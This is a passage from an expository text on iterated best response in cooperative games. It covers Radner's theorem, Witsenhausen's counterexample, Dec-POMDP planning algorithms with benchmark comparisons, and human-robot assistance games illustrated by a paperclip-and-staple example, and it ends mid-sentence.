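By Radner's theorem, no other pair of strategies, linear or nonlinear, does better. This is easy to check, because a single manager who saw both observations would estimate θ as (s + t)/3, which is what Lena and Tom produce together. The optimum is not unique, since Lena could always bake 5 more and Tom 5 less with the same loss.

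The bakeries are a linear-quadratic-Gaussian team. In such teams, the best response to linear strategies is linear, so solving linear equations gives a linear fixed point, which Radner's theorem shows is a global optimum. But *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that team problems in general are NP-hard, so a fast method for all of them would also solve many other problems that nobody can solve quickly.

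The theorem also needs a finite number of players. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, point out that when infinitely many players share an average cost, no finite number of them can change that average. A plan can therefore be a person-by-person optimum just because no single player can affect the cost. They prove that, under convexity, symmetry and further technical conditions, the best plans for finite teams approach a global optimum for the infinite team as the number of players grows.

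### Payoffs with a kink

Two workers hold the ends of a shelf at heights x and y. Each unit of tilt costs 3, and each unit by which the two heights' total misses 2 costs 1, so the cost is

3|x − y| + |x + y − 2|.

This cost is convex, but it has a kink wherever the shelf is level. The cost is 2 at (0, 0). A worker who raises one end by a small amount h lowers the height cost by h but raises the tilt cost by 3h. If both workers raise their ends to 1, the total cost is 0.

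Every level position is a fixed point. Whichever worker moves first matches the other's height, and the procedure then stops, even if the shelf is far from the right height.

If the workers' penalty is instead 3(x − y)² + (x + y − 2)², the kink disappears. Each worker's best response is halfway between the other's height and 1, so from (0, 0) they move to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. A very small tilt now adds much less to the penalty than the accompanying gain in height removes.

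A method that optimises both heights at once can solve the original problem without getting stuck at the kink. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* shows how to do this for payoffs made of flat pieces. Here, the linear program minimises 3v + w, where v must be at least x − y and y − x, and w must be at least x + y − 2 and 2 − x − y.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

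Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 what can happen when one player's action affects another's information. An object starts at a random position x₀, and a first controller, who sees x₀ exactly, moves the object to x₁. A second controller sees x₁ plus noise of variance 1 and guesses the position as g. They share the cost

k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (x₁ − g)².

Researchers often use k = 0.2 and give x₀ a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.

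If the second controller's guess is a fixed multiple of its observation, the first controller's best response is to make x₁ a fixed multiple of x₀. The second controller's best response to that is linear too, so a run that starts with a linear strategy produces only linear strategies. In almost every such run, the object ends up keeping either about 96% or about 4% of its original displacement. The expected cost is 0.96 in both cases.

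The controllers can do much better if the first one uses the object's position as a signal. Suppose it moves the object to 4 if x₀ is positive and to −4 if x₀ is negative. The noise is rarely large enough to make one position look like the other, so the second controller's guess is nearly always right, and the total cost falls to about 0.365. *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder* (2025) also finds that a two-point strategy can beat the best linear one for some parameter values. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) examines when linear strategies are optimal.

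The cost is convex in x₁ and g, but the expected cost is not convex in the controllers' strategies. Suppose the first controller reverses its signal, moving positive starts to −4 and negative starts to 4. The second controller can keep its strategy, and the cost rises to about 2.9 because the object travels further. The average of the two signalling strategies always moves the object to 0, but the second controller usually still guesses a number near 4 or −4, so the cost is about 13.9. If the expected cost were convex, it would be at most 1.64, the average of the two signalling strategies' costs.

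Using more than two positions lowers the cost further. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) reports a cost of 0.1712 with seven positions: 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8. It also cites an earlier finding that slightly sloped steps have a lower cost than flat ones. The slope is a best response. Where the second controller always guesses m, the first controller does best to leave the object 1/26 of its original distance from m, because moving it the rest of the way would raise the total cost.

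The iterative search in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) reached a cost of 0.16692462, the lowest known at the time. The search assumes nothing about the shape of the strategies, so it can find step-shaped strategies, which a run restricted to linear strategies cannot.

Other searches look for strategies that no small change to one controller's action can improve. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (2019) describes a leading algorithm of this kind. Its raw results are "noisy", with similar observations leading to quite different actions, so a second step replaces each action with the best of those used at nearby observations. One likely reason for the noise is that, for a given x₀, moving to either of two neighbouring steps can be locally optimal, whereas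 a full best response would compare both.

Convexity is sufficient for the theorem's conclusion, but a linear strategy can be optimal without it. Yüksel and Saldi describe a communication problem in which a sender observes a random number and transmits a signal through noise to a receiver, who guesses the number. The problem isn't convex, yet the best strategies are linear. If the number and the noise have variance 1 and sending a signal z costs 0.04z², the best expected cost is 0.36. But always transmitting 0 and always guessing 0 is also a fixed point, with an expected cost of 1, because neither player can lower the cost by changing strategy alone.

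Signalling loses its purpose if the second player already knows everything the first knew. In Witsenhausen's problem, a second controller who also saw x₀ could work out x₁ from the first controller's strategy, so the first controller could leave the object alone and the cost would be 0. An information structure is called partially nested if every player whose observations depend on another's action also knows what that other player knew. Ho and Chu showed in 1972 that linear strategies are optimal in linear-quadratic-Gaussian teams with this structure.

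### Games without a shared payoff

In two-player zero-sum games, all equilibria are equally good for each player. Let u be Mia's payoff, and let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria, with Mia's strategy first. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′).

The first inequality holds because x is Mia's best response to y, and the second because Dan's y′ minimizes Mia's payoff from x′. Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequalities, so the payoffs are equal. Iterated best response may still never reach an equilibrium, as in Matching Pennies.

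In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the procedure always stops, but at a poor outcome for both players. Two suspects can each cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by giving evidence. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, so each defects at the first opportunity. They end with 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

Whether the procedure converges and whether its result is good are therefore separate questions.

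| Game | Does the procedure settle? | Quality of the fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Bakeries | yes | best possible |
| Café game | yes | 10, 6 or 3.75 for each friend |
| Matching Pennies | not from pure strategies | the most each player can guarantee |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | worse for both than cooperation |

When players' payoffs differ, there may be no outcome that is best for everyone. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if at least one player prefers it and nobody is worse off. Mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates mutual defection, but it does not dominate the outcome where one player defects alone, because the defector gets 4 there.

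The price of anarchy measures the players' combined loss by dividing the highest possible total payoff by the total at the worst equilibrium. For costs, it is the worst equilibrium's total divided by the lowest possible total. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed this kind of comparison in 1999. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ratio is 6/2 = 3. For Cournot's two owners, who earn 16 each in equilibrium and could earn 18 each, it is 1.125.

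Pareto dominance uses only each player's own ranking of the outcomes, while the price of anarchy adds different people's payoffs together. The price of anarchy also depends on whose payoffs are counted. With ten firms in Cournot's market, it rises to about 3 when only the firms' profits are counted, but buyers benefit from the lower price.

### Equilibria that softened best responses can learn

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) links convergence to a form of Pareto optimality. It studies players who all move a fraction η of the way towards their softened best responses in each round, where τ again sets how soft the responses are.

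The condition uses a matrix J, which describes how a change in one player's probabilities alters the other players' incentives to change theirs. An equilibrium is uniformly stable if the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J are purely imaginary for every positive definite matrix H with one block per player and zeros elsewhere. The blocks represent different ways players might change their probabilities in response to incentives. Roughly, play near a uniformly stable equilibrium tends to circle it, however the players adjust.

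Near the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, let x and y be the amounts by which Mia's and Dan's probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. Mia's payoff is 4xy and Dan's is −4xy. The eigenvalues of J are ±4i, and they stay imaginary for every allowed H, so the equilibrium is uniformly stable. With entropy as the bonus for spreading choices, play that starts nearby converges if

η < 2τ²/(1 + τ²).

When τ is 0.1, each step must cover less than about 2% of the distance to the softened best response. Larger steps make play spiral outwards.

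The convergence theorem assumes that the game has a unique equilibrium, in which every player gives every pure strategy some probability, and that uniform stability holds throughout a neighbourhood of it. If η is small enough, softened best responses then converge from nearby starts for any smooth, strictly convex penalty on concentrating one's choices. As τ shrinks, their limits approach the Nash equilibrium. If the equilibrium isn't uniformly stable, some such penalty makes the process unstable around it once τ is small, whatever η is. So and Ma extend the convergence result to equilibria with unused strategies, provided each unused strategy is strictly worse than those in use and the penalties meet further conditions.

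A fully mixed equilibrium with uniform stability throughout a neighbourhood is also locally "strategically Pareto optimal". This means that no nearby joint change of strategies gives every player more than it would have received by keeping its equilibrium strategy while the others changed. The proof does not require the equilibrium to be unique.

The subtraction removes much of what people usually mean by a collectively good outcome. Suppose Mia receives an extra 3 whenever Dan shows heads, and Dan an extra 3 whenever Mia does. Neither controls their own bonus, so their best responses and the equilibrium stay the same. Each player's expected payoff at the equilibrium is now 1.5. Both would do better if they always showed heads, which would give Mia 4 and Dan 2, but the equilibrium is still strategically Pareto optimal. Even mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is strategically Pareto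 optimal, because cooperating always gives a player 1 less than defecting against the same move.

The theorem is of almost no use for teams with a shared payoff. In a common-payoff game, J is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and can be purely imaginary only if they are all zero. If they are all zero throughout a neighbourhood of a fully mixed equilibrium, every joint plan has the same payoff. At the café game's mixed equilibrium, the eigenvalues are 16 and −16, so when τ is small, Ruth and Omar drift away from it and usually settle near one of the two cafés, possibly B.

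## Alternating policy search in teams with partial information

Engineers planning for a team of robots often face a common-payoff game with many steps, in which each robot sees only part of what happens. Iterated best response suits such problems because it replaces one very large search over joint plans with a series of single-agent planning problems, for which good software exists.

### Dec-POMDPs and the cost of exact planning

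The standard model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these parts:

- a finite set of agents, each with its own actions and its own possible observations
- a finite set of states, with a probability distribution b₀ over the starting state
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a leads from state s to state s′
- an observation function O(a, s′, o), the probability that the agents then receive joint observation o, of which each sees only its own part
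- a reward R(s, a) that all the agents share
- a horizon H, the number of steps, and a discount factor γ that reduces the weight of later rewards

An agent's policy gives an action for every history of its own actions and observations. The team's payoff is the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over all steps.

Dec-Tiger, which Ranjit Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003, is a small example. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent either listens or opens one of the doors. If both listen, each hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side otherwise. They hear independently and cannot tell each other what they heard. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger and treasure are randomly placed again, and that step's sounds carry no information.

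| Joint action | Shared reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | −101 |

Over three steps, a policy needs an action for the start, one for each possible first growl and one for each of the four possible pairs of growls. That makes seven choices among three actions, or 2,187 policies per agent and about 4.8 million policy pairs. Wu, Zilberstein and Chen (2012), in *Rollout Sampling Policy Iteration for Decentralized POMDPs*, give the general count for m agents with |A| actions and |Ω| observations each:

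(|A|^((|Ω|ᴴ − 1)/(|Ω| − 1)))ᵐ.

For Dec-Tiger this is about 2 × 10¹⁴ with four steps and 4 × 10²⁹ with five.

Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in 2002 that solving finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class. Computer scientists have proved that NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but they only suspect this of PLS-complete problems. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026) report in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* that approximation does not avoid the difficulty. With an unlimited horizon the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

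### One agent's problem when the others' policies are fixed

Once the second agent's policy is fixed, the first agent can treat its partner as part of the environment. Its problem is then a POMDP, the one-agent version of the model. An agent in a POMDP can act optimally by keeping a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state, and updating it after each observation.

The hidden state has to include the partner's observation history as well as the tiger's position, because the partner's next action depends on what it has heard. Suppose the second agent listens twice, opens the door away from the growls if both came from the same side, and otherwise listens again. The first agent has also listened twice and heard both growls on the left. By Bayes' rule, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97. Whichever side the tiger is on, the partner has heard two correct growls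 with probability 0.72, one of each with probability 0.26 and two wrong ones with probability 0.02. Opening the right-hand door has an expected value of about 11.1, compared with about 3.7 for listening, so the first agent should open that door.

### Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies

In 2003, Nair and colleagues turned this observation into a planning algorithm called Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP). JESP applies iterated best response to a Dec-POMDP, updating the agents' policies in rotation. At each turn, the program constructs the POMDP that one agent faces and solves it to find a best response. It keeps the new policy only if it raises the team's expected payoff.

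The original algorithm had two ways to solve the POMDP, as You, Thomas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP*. The exhaustive form evaluates every policy open to the agent, which means 2,187 in three-step Dec-Tiger. The dynamic-programming form works backwards from the last step. With h steps left and belief b, it computes

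V_h(b) = maxₐ [r(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V_{h−1}(b′)],

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and b′ is the updated belief after action a and observation o. In three-step Dec-Tiger an agent can reach at most 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 beliefs, so the program compares 129 action values. With four steps it compares 777, while the exhaustive form would need to evaluate more than 14 million policies. Long horizons remain expensive, because the number of histories that the partner may have seen doubles with every growl.

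Suppose both agents start with the policy of always listening, which earns −6 over three steps without discounting. The first agent's best response is to listen twice and open a door if the growls agree. This raises the expected payoff to −0.28. The second agent's best response is to do the same, which raises the payoff to 5.19, and the search stops there.

If both agents instead start by always opening the left door, they expect −15 at each step, or −45 in total. If one agent switched to listening, the expected reward for that step would fall to −46, and if it switched to the right door, the reward would fall to −100. Listening also gives no useful information for later, because the tiger moves when the partner opens a door. JESP therefore stops immediately, 50 points below the result of the other run.

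### Controllers for unlimited horizons

A policy for an unlimited horizon cannot list an action for every history. Inf-JESP, an algorithm by You and colleagues, therefore represents each policy as a finite-state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of nodes. Each node specifies an action and, for each observation, the node to enter next. The algorithm can then use each other agent's current node in place of its growing history. The hidden state in an agent's POMDP consists of the state of the world, the other agents' nodes and the agent's own latest observation.

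The proof that the search stops is a counting argument. A controller with K nodes has one of |A| actions at each node and one of K successors for each node and observation, so an agent has at most

|A|ᴷ · K^(K|Ω|)

different controllers. The team therefore has finitely many combinations, and the search must stop for the same reason as in any finite common-payoff game. The result is a Nash equilibrium among controllers of that size.

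This proof assumes a solver that always finds the best K-node controller. The program in the experiments uses SARSOP, an approximate solver, with a five-second limit, and does not enforce the controller size K. The program still discards any controller that fails to improve the payoff, but the result may only be close to an equilibrium.

You et al. also point out that unlimited random restarts find a global optimum with probability 1. This guarantee is weak because drawing controllers at random and keeping the best would eventually do the same.

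### Planning with a simulator

Inf-JESP needs the exact probabilities of every transition and observation. Engineers often have only a simulator, which takes a state and a joint action and returns a sample of what happens next. *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) presents MC-JESP, a version of the method that needs only a simulator. To build a best response, the program runs simulations from the initial belief to choose an action for the first node. It then simulates that action, groups the outcomes by observation and creates a node for each resulting belief. If a belief is close to that of an existing node, or the controller is full, it reuses the nearest node.

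With unlimited simulation, each step would give a true best response. In practice, the best responses and the evaluations are both estimates. The paper states that the search stops after finitely many iterations with probability 1, but doesn't prove this.

In Dec-Tiger, more simulation time per node raised the average result and reduced the spread, but it also made unusually good results less likely. A more accurate best response therefore does not always help when the researcher keeps only the best of many runs.

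Wu and colleagues had already combined alternating best responses with simulation, building policies one step at a time from the last step back to the first. They planned for up to 20 sensors that track moving targets, with about 3.5 billion joint actions. They gave no bound on how far the resulting policies could be from optimal, partly because changing one agent's policy at a time can end at a poor equilibrium.

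### How much the starting policy matters

FB-HSVI, a solver that treats the team's problem as one faced by a single central planner, gives near-optimal reference values for five standard problems. One is Dec-Tiger, and the others involve robots that collect cans and recharge, robots that try to meet on a grid, robots that work together to push boxes, and rovers that visit sites on Mars. The table gives discounted payoffs over an unlimited horizon, with γ = 0.9.

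| Problem | FB-HSVI | Inf-JESP, average random start | Inf-JESP, best of 100 random starts | Inf-JESP, two planned starts | MC-JESP, average start | MC-JESP, best of 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 13.45 | −35.47 | 13.44 | 13.44 and 13.44 | −2.33 | 13.44 |
| Recycling | 31.93 | 30.60 | 31.62 | 25.65 and 26.57 | 30.74 | 31.92 |
| Grid meeting | 5.80 | 5.79 | 5.81 | 5.81 and 5.81 | 5.80 | 5.81 |
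| Box pushing | 224.43 | not run | not run | 203.41 and 220.25 | 220.94 | 223.84 |
| Mars rovers | 26.94 | not run | not run | 26.91 and 24.17 | 25.89 | 26.45 |

The planned starts come from an easier problem in which the agents share all their observations. Inf-JESP solves that problem and then extracts a controller for each agent, either by following the partner's most probable observation or by choosing among the possibilities at random. MC-JESP uses a similar planned start but relies on simulation, so the start varies between runs.

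FB-HSVI's values are close to optimal, so the gaps in this table show roughly how far each result falls short of the optimum. Dec-Tiger has the largest gap for a single random start, but restarts or a planned start remove nearly all of it. In the recycling problem, both planned starts give worse results than the average random start. Starting from a plan that relies on shared information can evidently lead the agents to a worse equilibrium when they have to act without that information.

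### Benchmark results from 2026

Sinha and colleagues limit each agent to a few memory states and change iterated best response in two ways. First, the agents begin with a risk-seeking objective, which gives extra weight to high rewards, and gradually return to the ordinary one. Suppose two agents get 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b, and −10 otherwise, and one of them chooses a with probability 0.9. The other agent's ordinary best response is a, worth 0.8 on average. If it maximises the average of e^payoff instead, a scores about 6.7 and b about 40, so it switches to b. Second, each update moves only part of the way towards the new policy, so the agents keep visiting situations they would otherwise stop exploring.

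The table compares this method, RS-CPI, with FB-HSVI and a newer heuristic solver, PF-MAA\*. RS-CPI's values are the best of five random starts with two memory states. The other solvers' policies can use longer histories.

| Problem and number of steps | RS-CPI | Better of the other two solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 10 | 13.76 | 15.18 |
| Dec-Tiger, 100 | 120.30 | 170.91 |
| Recycling, 1,000 | 3,077.63 | 3,078.02 |
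| Box pushing, 10 | 223.78 | 224.28 |
| Box pushing, 50 | 1,192.46 | 1,209.80 |
| Mars rovers, 100 | 252.63 | 249.92 |

Without the two changes, iterated best response scores −20 in ten-step Dec-Tiger and no more than about 404 in 50-step box pushing. In the recycling problem, omitting them lowers its score very little.

Two agents earn −20 by listening at every step. As the three-step run showed, this is not a Nash equilibrium, since one agent could gain by listening twice and opening a door when the growls agree. But this algorithm updates an agent's policy for only one time step at a time. To gain, the agent would have to store the first growl at one step and act on it at a later step, and neither change helps without the other. A search that updates single steps separately can therefore get stuck where a full best response would not.

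Limited memory explains only part of the remaining gap to the other solvers. In 50-step Dec-Tiger, RS-CPI reaches 71.64 with three memory states but only 69.71 with four. Agents with four states could leave one unused and score 71.64, so the search must have stopped at least 1.93 short of the best four-state policy pair.

For long horizons, the best known value may be well below the optimum. RS-CPI beats both FB-HSVI and PF-MAA\* in the 100-step rover problem. In 20-step Dec-Tiger, it reaches 31.58 with three memory states, while FB-HSVI reaches 28.75 and PF-MAA\* reaches 29.12. A method's distance from the best known value is therefore only a lower bound on its distance from the optimum.

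The optimum is also unknown in the larger problems in *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026). Chance affects only the starting state in these problems, so one agent's best-response problem is deterministic if the other agents' controllers are fixed and deterministic. Each observation can then only rule out possible states, which a specialised solver can exploit. The resulting method, IDPP, starts by having each agent plan as if the others knew the true state.

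In the traveller problem, two agents cross a grid in which some edges may be blocked, and each earns 500 for reaching its goal. In the collecting problem, two agents earn 100 for each box they deliver. These rewards, before travel costs and discounting, give an upper limit on the payoff.

| Problem | Starting policies alone | IDPP | Better of Inf-JESP and MC-JESP | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
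| Traveller, 3 × 3 grid, 5 uncertain edges | 682 | 913 | 918 | 1,000 |
| Traveller, 5 × 5 grid, 14 uncertain edges | 517 | 873 | 531 | 1,000 |
| Collecting, 4 × 3 grid, 2 boxes | 119 | 184 | 186 | 200 |
| Collecting, 5 × 5 grid, 4 boxes | 186 | 316 | 237 | 400 |

The best responses raise the payoff of the starting policies by about a third in the first problem and by more than half in the other three. IDPP does slightly worse than Inf-JESP on the two small problems, so its payoff there is at least that far below the optimum. Inf-JESP could not finish the large problems within the memory and time limits. An exact solver ran out of memory on even the smallest traveller problem, with a horizon of only ten steps. For the largest collecting problem, the figures show only that the optimum lies between 316 and 400.

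### One global agent and many local agents

Alternating search can also handle very large teams if most members are interchangeable. Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, consider one global agent, such as a central controller, and n identical local agents, such as robots. At each step the global agent sees its own state and those of k randomly chosen local agents. Each local agent sees its own state and the global agent's. The shared reward is

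r_g(s_g, a_g) + (1/n) Σᵢ r_l(sᵢ, s_g, aᵢ),

where s and a stand for states and actions, g marks the global agent, and i runs over the local ones.

The local agents all use the same policy, so the search alternates between only two policies. With the local policy fixed, the global agent learns a near-best response in a smaller system with just k local agents. The global agent needs to know only what share of them is in each state, which is why the method is called "mean-field". The algorithm then fixes the global policy and improves the local one. A local agent cannot predict the global agent's action from what it sees, because that action depends on k agents' states. The algorithm therefore simulates k copies of the local agent and updates them one after another within each time step.

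The algorithm accepts a new policy only if it raises the estimated value by more than 2η, where η bounds the learning error, and stops when a proposed policy falls short of that. Because payoffs have an upper limit, it can accept only a limited number of improvements. With high probability, the final policies form a 2η-approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain more than 2η by changing alone. Apart from logarithmic factors, η shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, because the proportions in a random sample of k agents typically differ from those in the whole population by about 1/√k.

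The constants in this bound are large. If the reward per step is at most 1 and γ is 0.9, the total payoff is at most 10, but 2η is at least 2,000/√k. The guarantee is therefore uninformative until k exceeds 40,000.

Anand and Karmarkar explain that they aim for an equilibrium because the best centralised policy would need to observe every agent's state, which the communication limits rule out. Even among the policies these limits allow, the method may miss the best pair, because reaching it may require the global and local policies to change together. A larger k reduces the sampling error but does not remove this obstacle, so even a perfectly accurate version of the algorithm could stop at a poor equilibrium.

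## Assistance games, where a human and a robot share one payoff

The robot teams in the previous section planned with a known reward function, but a household robot has to help a person whose goals it doesn't yet know. An assistance game is a common-payoff game between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that must infer it from what the human does. Applying iterated best response to such a game adapts the human's policy to how the robot learns and the robot's policy to how the human teaches.

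### The model

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known version, CIRL. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest base case of a wider class of assistance games. CIRL's states, actions, transition function and discount factor are like those of a Dec-POMDP. It adds a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ and a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ. Both players receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ is the robot's.

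Chance draws the starting state and θ, and only the human sees θ. At every step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The human's policy can therefore depend on θ and the history of play, while the robot's can depend only on the history. Both players know P₀, so the robot starts with a correct prior.

The reward contains no bonus for teaching or learning. The human has a reason to teach, and the robot to learn, only because a better-informed robot gets more reward for both of them. In economic models of employment, by contrast, an employee has wishes of his own, and the employer must pay him to act against them. In CIRL, the players can miss the highest possible payoff only because the robot lacks information or because their policies are poorly coordinated.

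A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP in which θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a game can therefore be rewritten as a POMDP, and that some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. So a search can be limited to policies of that form, a much smaller set that still contains an optimal pair. The paper gives iterated best response as an example of an approximate method that this result can justify.

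The theorem does not show that the search will find the best pair. That pair is what the players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ, and the paper leaves to future work how two independent actors come to play best responses to each other. Solving the POMDP instead is also hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) points out that the POMDP's number of actions grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best joint payoff.

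Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, stress that the same human action can change the robot's belief in different ways, depending on which policy the robot attributes to the human. So whenever iterated best response replaces the human's policy, the robot has to reinterpret each human action.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as a best response

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It normally assumes that the behaviour is the best, or nearly the best, way to earn that reward. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that IRL in effect assumes the person doesn't know the robot is watching. Someone who did know would probably behave differently, to be more informative.

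He also warned against having a robot adopt the reward it infers as its own. A robot that did this after watching a person's morning routine would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In CIRL the robot always maximises the human's reward, so it should have the coffee ready while the person washes.

To connect inverse reinforcement learning with best responses, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study games with two phases. In the learning phase, the human gives a demonstration while the robot watches or takes turns acting. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone. They define the expert policy, πᴱ, as the one that maximizes immediate reward in the learning phase, as if there were no robot.

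If the human's policy is fixed at πᴱ, the robot's best response is to use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each θ given the demonstration, and then act to maximise the expected reward. The first step is IRL. Many IRL algorithms instead model the human as someone who makes random mistakes, but makes a mistake less often the more reward it loses, so they support best responses to that noisier policy.

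But πᴱ may not be the human's best response to this robot. Write br(π) for the best response to a policy π. The paper proves that there are games in which

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ.

If the robot assumes it is watching an expert maximize reward, the human can have a reason to give a less rewarding demonstration that teaches the robot more. In some games the most rewarding demonstration is also the most informative, so the human has no reason to change.

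### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She first makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Both receive the total value of everything made.

The reward is linear in θ, so the robot's best choice depends only on the mean of its belief, m. On average, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and 50 of each are worth 50. The robot should make staples if m is below 4/9, paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

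An expert makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 1/2, all three choices are worth 1 to her, and in the paper she then makes one of each. A robot that expects an expert and sees two staples concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 1/2. Its mean is then 1/4, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips it makes 90 paperclips, and if it sees one of each it concludes that θ = 1/2 and makes 50 of each. This policy pair has an expected payoff of

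2 ∫₀^(1/2) 92(1 − θ) dθ = 69.

The factor of 2 covers the values of θ above 1/2, which mirror those below.

Now the human responds to this robot. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples.

| She makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

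She should make one of each. This costs her 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's work by 4.10.

In general, her three choices lead to totals of 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. One of each is best when 51 is at least as large as the other two, which means

41/92 ≤ θ ≤ 51/92,

or roughly from 0.446 to 0.554. These are the thresholds that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report for the game's optimal equilibrium.

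The robot then reconsiders. Two staples now mean that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so 90 staples are still best. One of each now means a θ between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean of 1/2, so 50 of each is still best. The robot has no reason to change, and the procedure stops. The expected payoff is

2 ∫₀^(41/92) 92(1 − θ) dθ + 51 × 10/92 = 63.73 + 5.54 = 69.27.

Teaching adds 0.27 on average, because it changes what the human does for only 11% of values of θ. In those cases the gain is as much as 5.

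If the robot knew θ from the start, the expected payoff would rise only slightly, from 69.272 at the equilibrium to 69.278. The human would always make her two favourite items, and the robot would always make the best of its three batches. Because the robot has only three options, it can learn nearly everything it needs from which of three possible demonstrations the human gives.

Iterated best response can reach the same equilibrium from a starting policy other than the expert one. The paper also considers a human who makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips above that. On seeing two staples, the robot acts as if θ were 1/6. Its best response to each demonstration is the same as before, so the human's next best response again leads to the equilibrium worth 69.27. If she kept her original policy, they would earn only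 68.11, slightly less than with the expert policy, because she would ask for 50 of each too often.

### Worse equilibria in the same game

The run from the expert policy ended well partly because the robot planned to make 50 of each item after seeing the human make one of each. The expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2, which has probability zero, so the robot's plan for that case does not affect its expected payoff. The robot in the run used Bayes' rule to choose 50 of each, but 90 staples would have been an equally good plan against the expert.

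Suppose the robot plans to make 90 staples if the human makes one paperclip and one staple. If she prefers staples, she does better to make two staples, since the robot will make 90 staples anyway, and if she prefers paperclips, she does better to make two paperclips. She therefore never gains by making one of each, so the expert policy is a best response. The robot gains nothing by changing its plan for a demonstration it never sees. This policy pair is therefore a fixed point, with an expected payoff of 69.00.

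The players stay there only because the robot's plan for the middle demonstration, which the human never uses, doesn't affect the payoff. The robot could switch that plan to 50 of each without changing the payoff, and the human would then gain by using the middle demonstration. Small mistakes by the human would also lead the players away. If she occasionally made one of each by accident, whatever her θ, the robot's mean estimate of θ after seeing it would be 1/2, and 50 of each would be its only best response.

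A robot can also start with the meanings the wrong way round. Suppose it makes 90 staples when it sees two paperclips, 90 paperclips when it sees two staples, and 50 of each when it sees one of each. A human who wants staples should then make two paperclips, which leads to a total of 2θ + 90(1 − θ) = 90 − 88θ. If she made two staples, the total would be 2(1 − θ) + 90θ = 2 + 88θ. One of each still leads to 51, so her best response is

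- two paperclips if θ is below 39/88
- one of each if θ is between 39/88 and 49/88
- two staples if θ is above 49/88.

Given this policy, the robot is right to read paperclips as a request for staples, because after seeing two paperclips its mean for θ is about 0.22. The procedure stops with an expected payoff of

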